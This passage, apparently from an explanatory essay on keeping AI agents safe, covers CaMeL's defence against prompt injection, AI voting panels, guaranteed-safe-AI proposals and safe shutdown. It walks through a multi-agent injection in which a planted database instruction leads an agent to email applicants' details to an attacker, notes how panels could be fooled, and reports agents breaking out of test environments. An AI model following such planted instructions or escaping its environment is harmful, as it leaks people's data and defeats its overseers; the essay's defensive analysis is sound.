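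Writing the whole program in advance makes the agent less flexible. If the cheapest filters are out of stock, an ordinary agent can look elsewhere, while a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. That implies a drop of about 27 points for the other three, so the drop may keep shrinking as models improve.

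CaMeL's security benefit also varied by model. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL and 0.5% with it. But GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, so on this benchmark CaMeL made it less useful without making it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying on that result, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large competition had some success against every frontier model. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, which may justify the 13-point loss in usefulness for an agent that handles money or medical records.

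The protection does not automatically extend to a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. An attacker had put an instruction in the database to send the same information to an outside address. The first two agents followed their plans correctly, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

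Their remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels. This stopped every attack in the tests but lowered the success rate on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points. The software still has a known gap: the interpreter can label a value as trusted when untrusted data influenced it indirectly. As with the Milano ventilator's valves, a proof about the design doesn't guarantee that the working version behaves as proved.

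CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The purpose of a payment request is explicit, but a click at a certain point could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for many possible screens in advance. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo's text-based tasks, and the agents retained at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent clicked it while following its approved plan. For these agents, a limit at the bank or firewall may be more practical than one on clicks.

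### When a blocked step leaves the job half done

Stopping individual dangerous actions doesn't always make the whole task safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights one in which intercepting most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agent to complete its tasks safely. Two later benchmarks show a similar pattern.

The family's agent could run into this problem if it cancelled a delayed $150 order for filters and then tried to place a $210 order with a faster supplier. The bank would refuse the second payment, and the patient would have no filters on the way. Each decision would be reasonable on its own, but the result would be worse than if the agent had done nothing. The agent should place the new order before it cancels the old one, or check first that the whole sequence fits within the cap.

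According to the survey, monitoring an agent while it runs is the most mature method and the only one with demonstrated use in working products. Its guarantees usually cover only one or a few steps. That is enough for a payment cap, which the bank can check one payment at a time, but not for a task that is dangerous because of the order of its steps.

### When AI models vote on each action

Fixed rules can miss a dangerous action that looks routine. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a folder of old backups to free disk space. The agent has permission and the command is valid, but the folder holds the only copy the company could use to restore its database.

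Their design, published in June 2026, sends each proposed change to a panel of two, four or seven AI models, depending on the risk. The models have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some can veto a change. They can read the evidence but can't act. A fixed program, the gate, carries out the change only if the right models have signed enough votes for it.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
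|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel did far better than the fixed rules because it could use the context that makes a deletion dangerous. The 0.3% error rate is less precise than it looks because it comes from two wrong approvals in 600 trials (120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times). He and Yu also wrote the scenarios from templates rather than taking them from a working company.

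The gate can guarantee that the vote took place, but not that the models were right. He and Yu say that they offer no mathematical guarantee of safety. When they simulated models whose errors were completely correlated, the mixed panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes, 28 times the measured rate. An attacker might correlate the errors this way by planting one misleading instruction in evidence that all the models read.

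Unlike the panel, a bank's $200 cap can't distinguish sensible purchases from foolish ones, but a persuasive argument won't get a $201 purchase past it. The two work well together if the panel can refuse actions that the fixed limits allow but can't approve actions that they forbid. In the backup example, a fixed rule could keep one copy where no agent can delete it, and the panel could review the other deletions.

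### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want much stronger assurance than a list of permitted actions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of powerful systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. It would have three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
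- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For example, the world model for the reference lung is the pressure equation, with a compliance anywhere between 10 and 30 mL/cmH2O, and the specification is the earlier lung pressure limit of 35 cmH2O. The verifier can prove that breaths of up to 300 mL are safe, as with the filter that assumed the lowest compliance.

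Besides an absolute guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm or, in harder cases, an estimate that becomes reliable with enough computation. They mainly argue that testing can't provide this assurance for a system that meets new situations and determined attackers. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory has since helped bring failures below 0.4% per decade.

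Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Other critics point to the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers proved properties of its software but not that the spacecraft would land safely.

A co-author of the proposal answers these objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The model doesn't have to be exact, as long as the range of outcomes it predicts includes what really happens, just as the range of compliances includes the lung's actual compliance. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with events and switch control to a simpler system when they don't match. Developers could also approve a system for a short period, after which it would shut down or enter a safe mode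 unless they could verify it again.

This answer is convincing for machines whose physics is well understood, and it leads back to the Simplex design, with its verified fallback. It is less convincing for an agent that gives advice. Engineers can assume the worst lung compliance and still allow a useful breath. If they modeled a reader as cautiously, they would have to allow for almost any reaction to a sentence, and they might be unable to prove any output safe except saying nothing.

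Writing the specification is also difficult. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that the formal rules researchers translate from ordinary language usually have the correct form but often the wrong meaning. A proof based on such a rule could give false confidence. AI may make proofs much easier to produce, but people would still have to decide whether the rule describes the harm they want to prevent.

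The idea has official support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas. Dalrymple led a programme on it, Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical work.

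ARIA has since changed that plan. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its mathematical tools, and would expand the tools instead, because frontier AI had advanced so fast. Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple in 2026. ARIA says on its current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. These are sensible places to start, because the system to be modelled is software or a circuit. Success there would be valuable, but would provide little evidence about whether anyone can guarantee that an agent gives honest advice.

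### When is it safe to cut the power?

Every AI system needs electricity, and a circuit breaker works the same way whatever the system is doing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that AI agents have broken out of test environments and lists a "power to stop" among the gaps in regulation.

Cutting the power to a computer prevents it from taking further actions but does not undo earlier ones. If the family unplugs the purchasing agent, its orders will still arrive, and any program it has started on another machine will keep running. Freezing the bank account is a better way to stop the spending because it works wherever the agent is running. It also leaves the agent's records available to anyone investigating what went wrong.

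A stop is safe only if something else can take over before harm begins. The table uses rough times to illustrate how much this can vary.

| System that stops | When harm might begin | What has to take over |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that summarises news | Probably never | Nothing |
| The family's purchasing agent | When the filters run out, perhaps in weeks | A family member who places the orders |
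| An agent that sorts alarms from home ventilators | Within minutes of a real emergency | Trained staff already on duty |
| A learned controller ventilating a paralysed patient | Within minutes | Another source of breaths |

The news agent is fail-safe, like an infusion pump. The alarm service has to be fail-operational because patients depend on it, even though it doesn't act directly on their lungs.

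A service can also become unsafe to stop even if the AI doesn't change. Suppose the alarm agent covers 2,000 patients, each with three alarms a day that would take a person ten minutes to handle. That is 1,000 hours of work a day, or about 42 people on duty around the clock. Those people may still be there when the service is new, but once the company has moved them to other jobs, switching off the agent would leave too few people to handle the alarms.

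Regular tests can reveal this latent failure, just as they can reveal a worn-out backup battery. The company could hand all alarms to its staff for an hour each month, with the agent ready to resume if they fall behind. If they can't keep up, the company should hire more people or reduce the number of patients who depend on the agent.

A stop can also be automatic. If the purchasing agent's bank permission expires every week unless the family renews it, the agent can spend at most $1,400 even if everyone forgets. The same rule would be dangerous for the alarm service, where a manager who forgot to renew the permission could leave 2,000 patients without anyone to answer their alarms. When that permission expires, the service should call in staff first and switch off the agent only once they have taken over.
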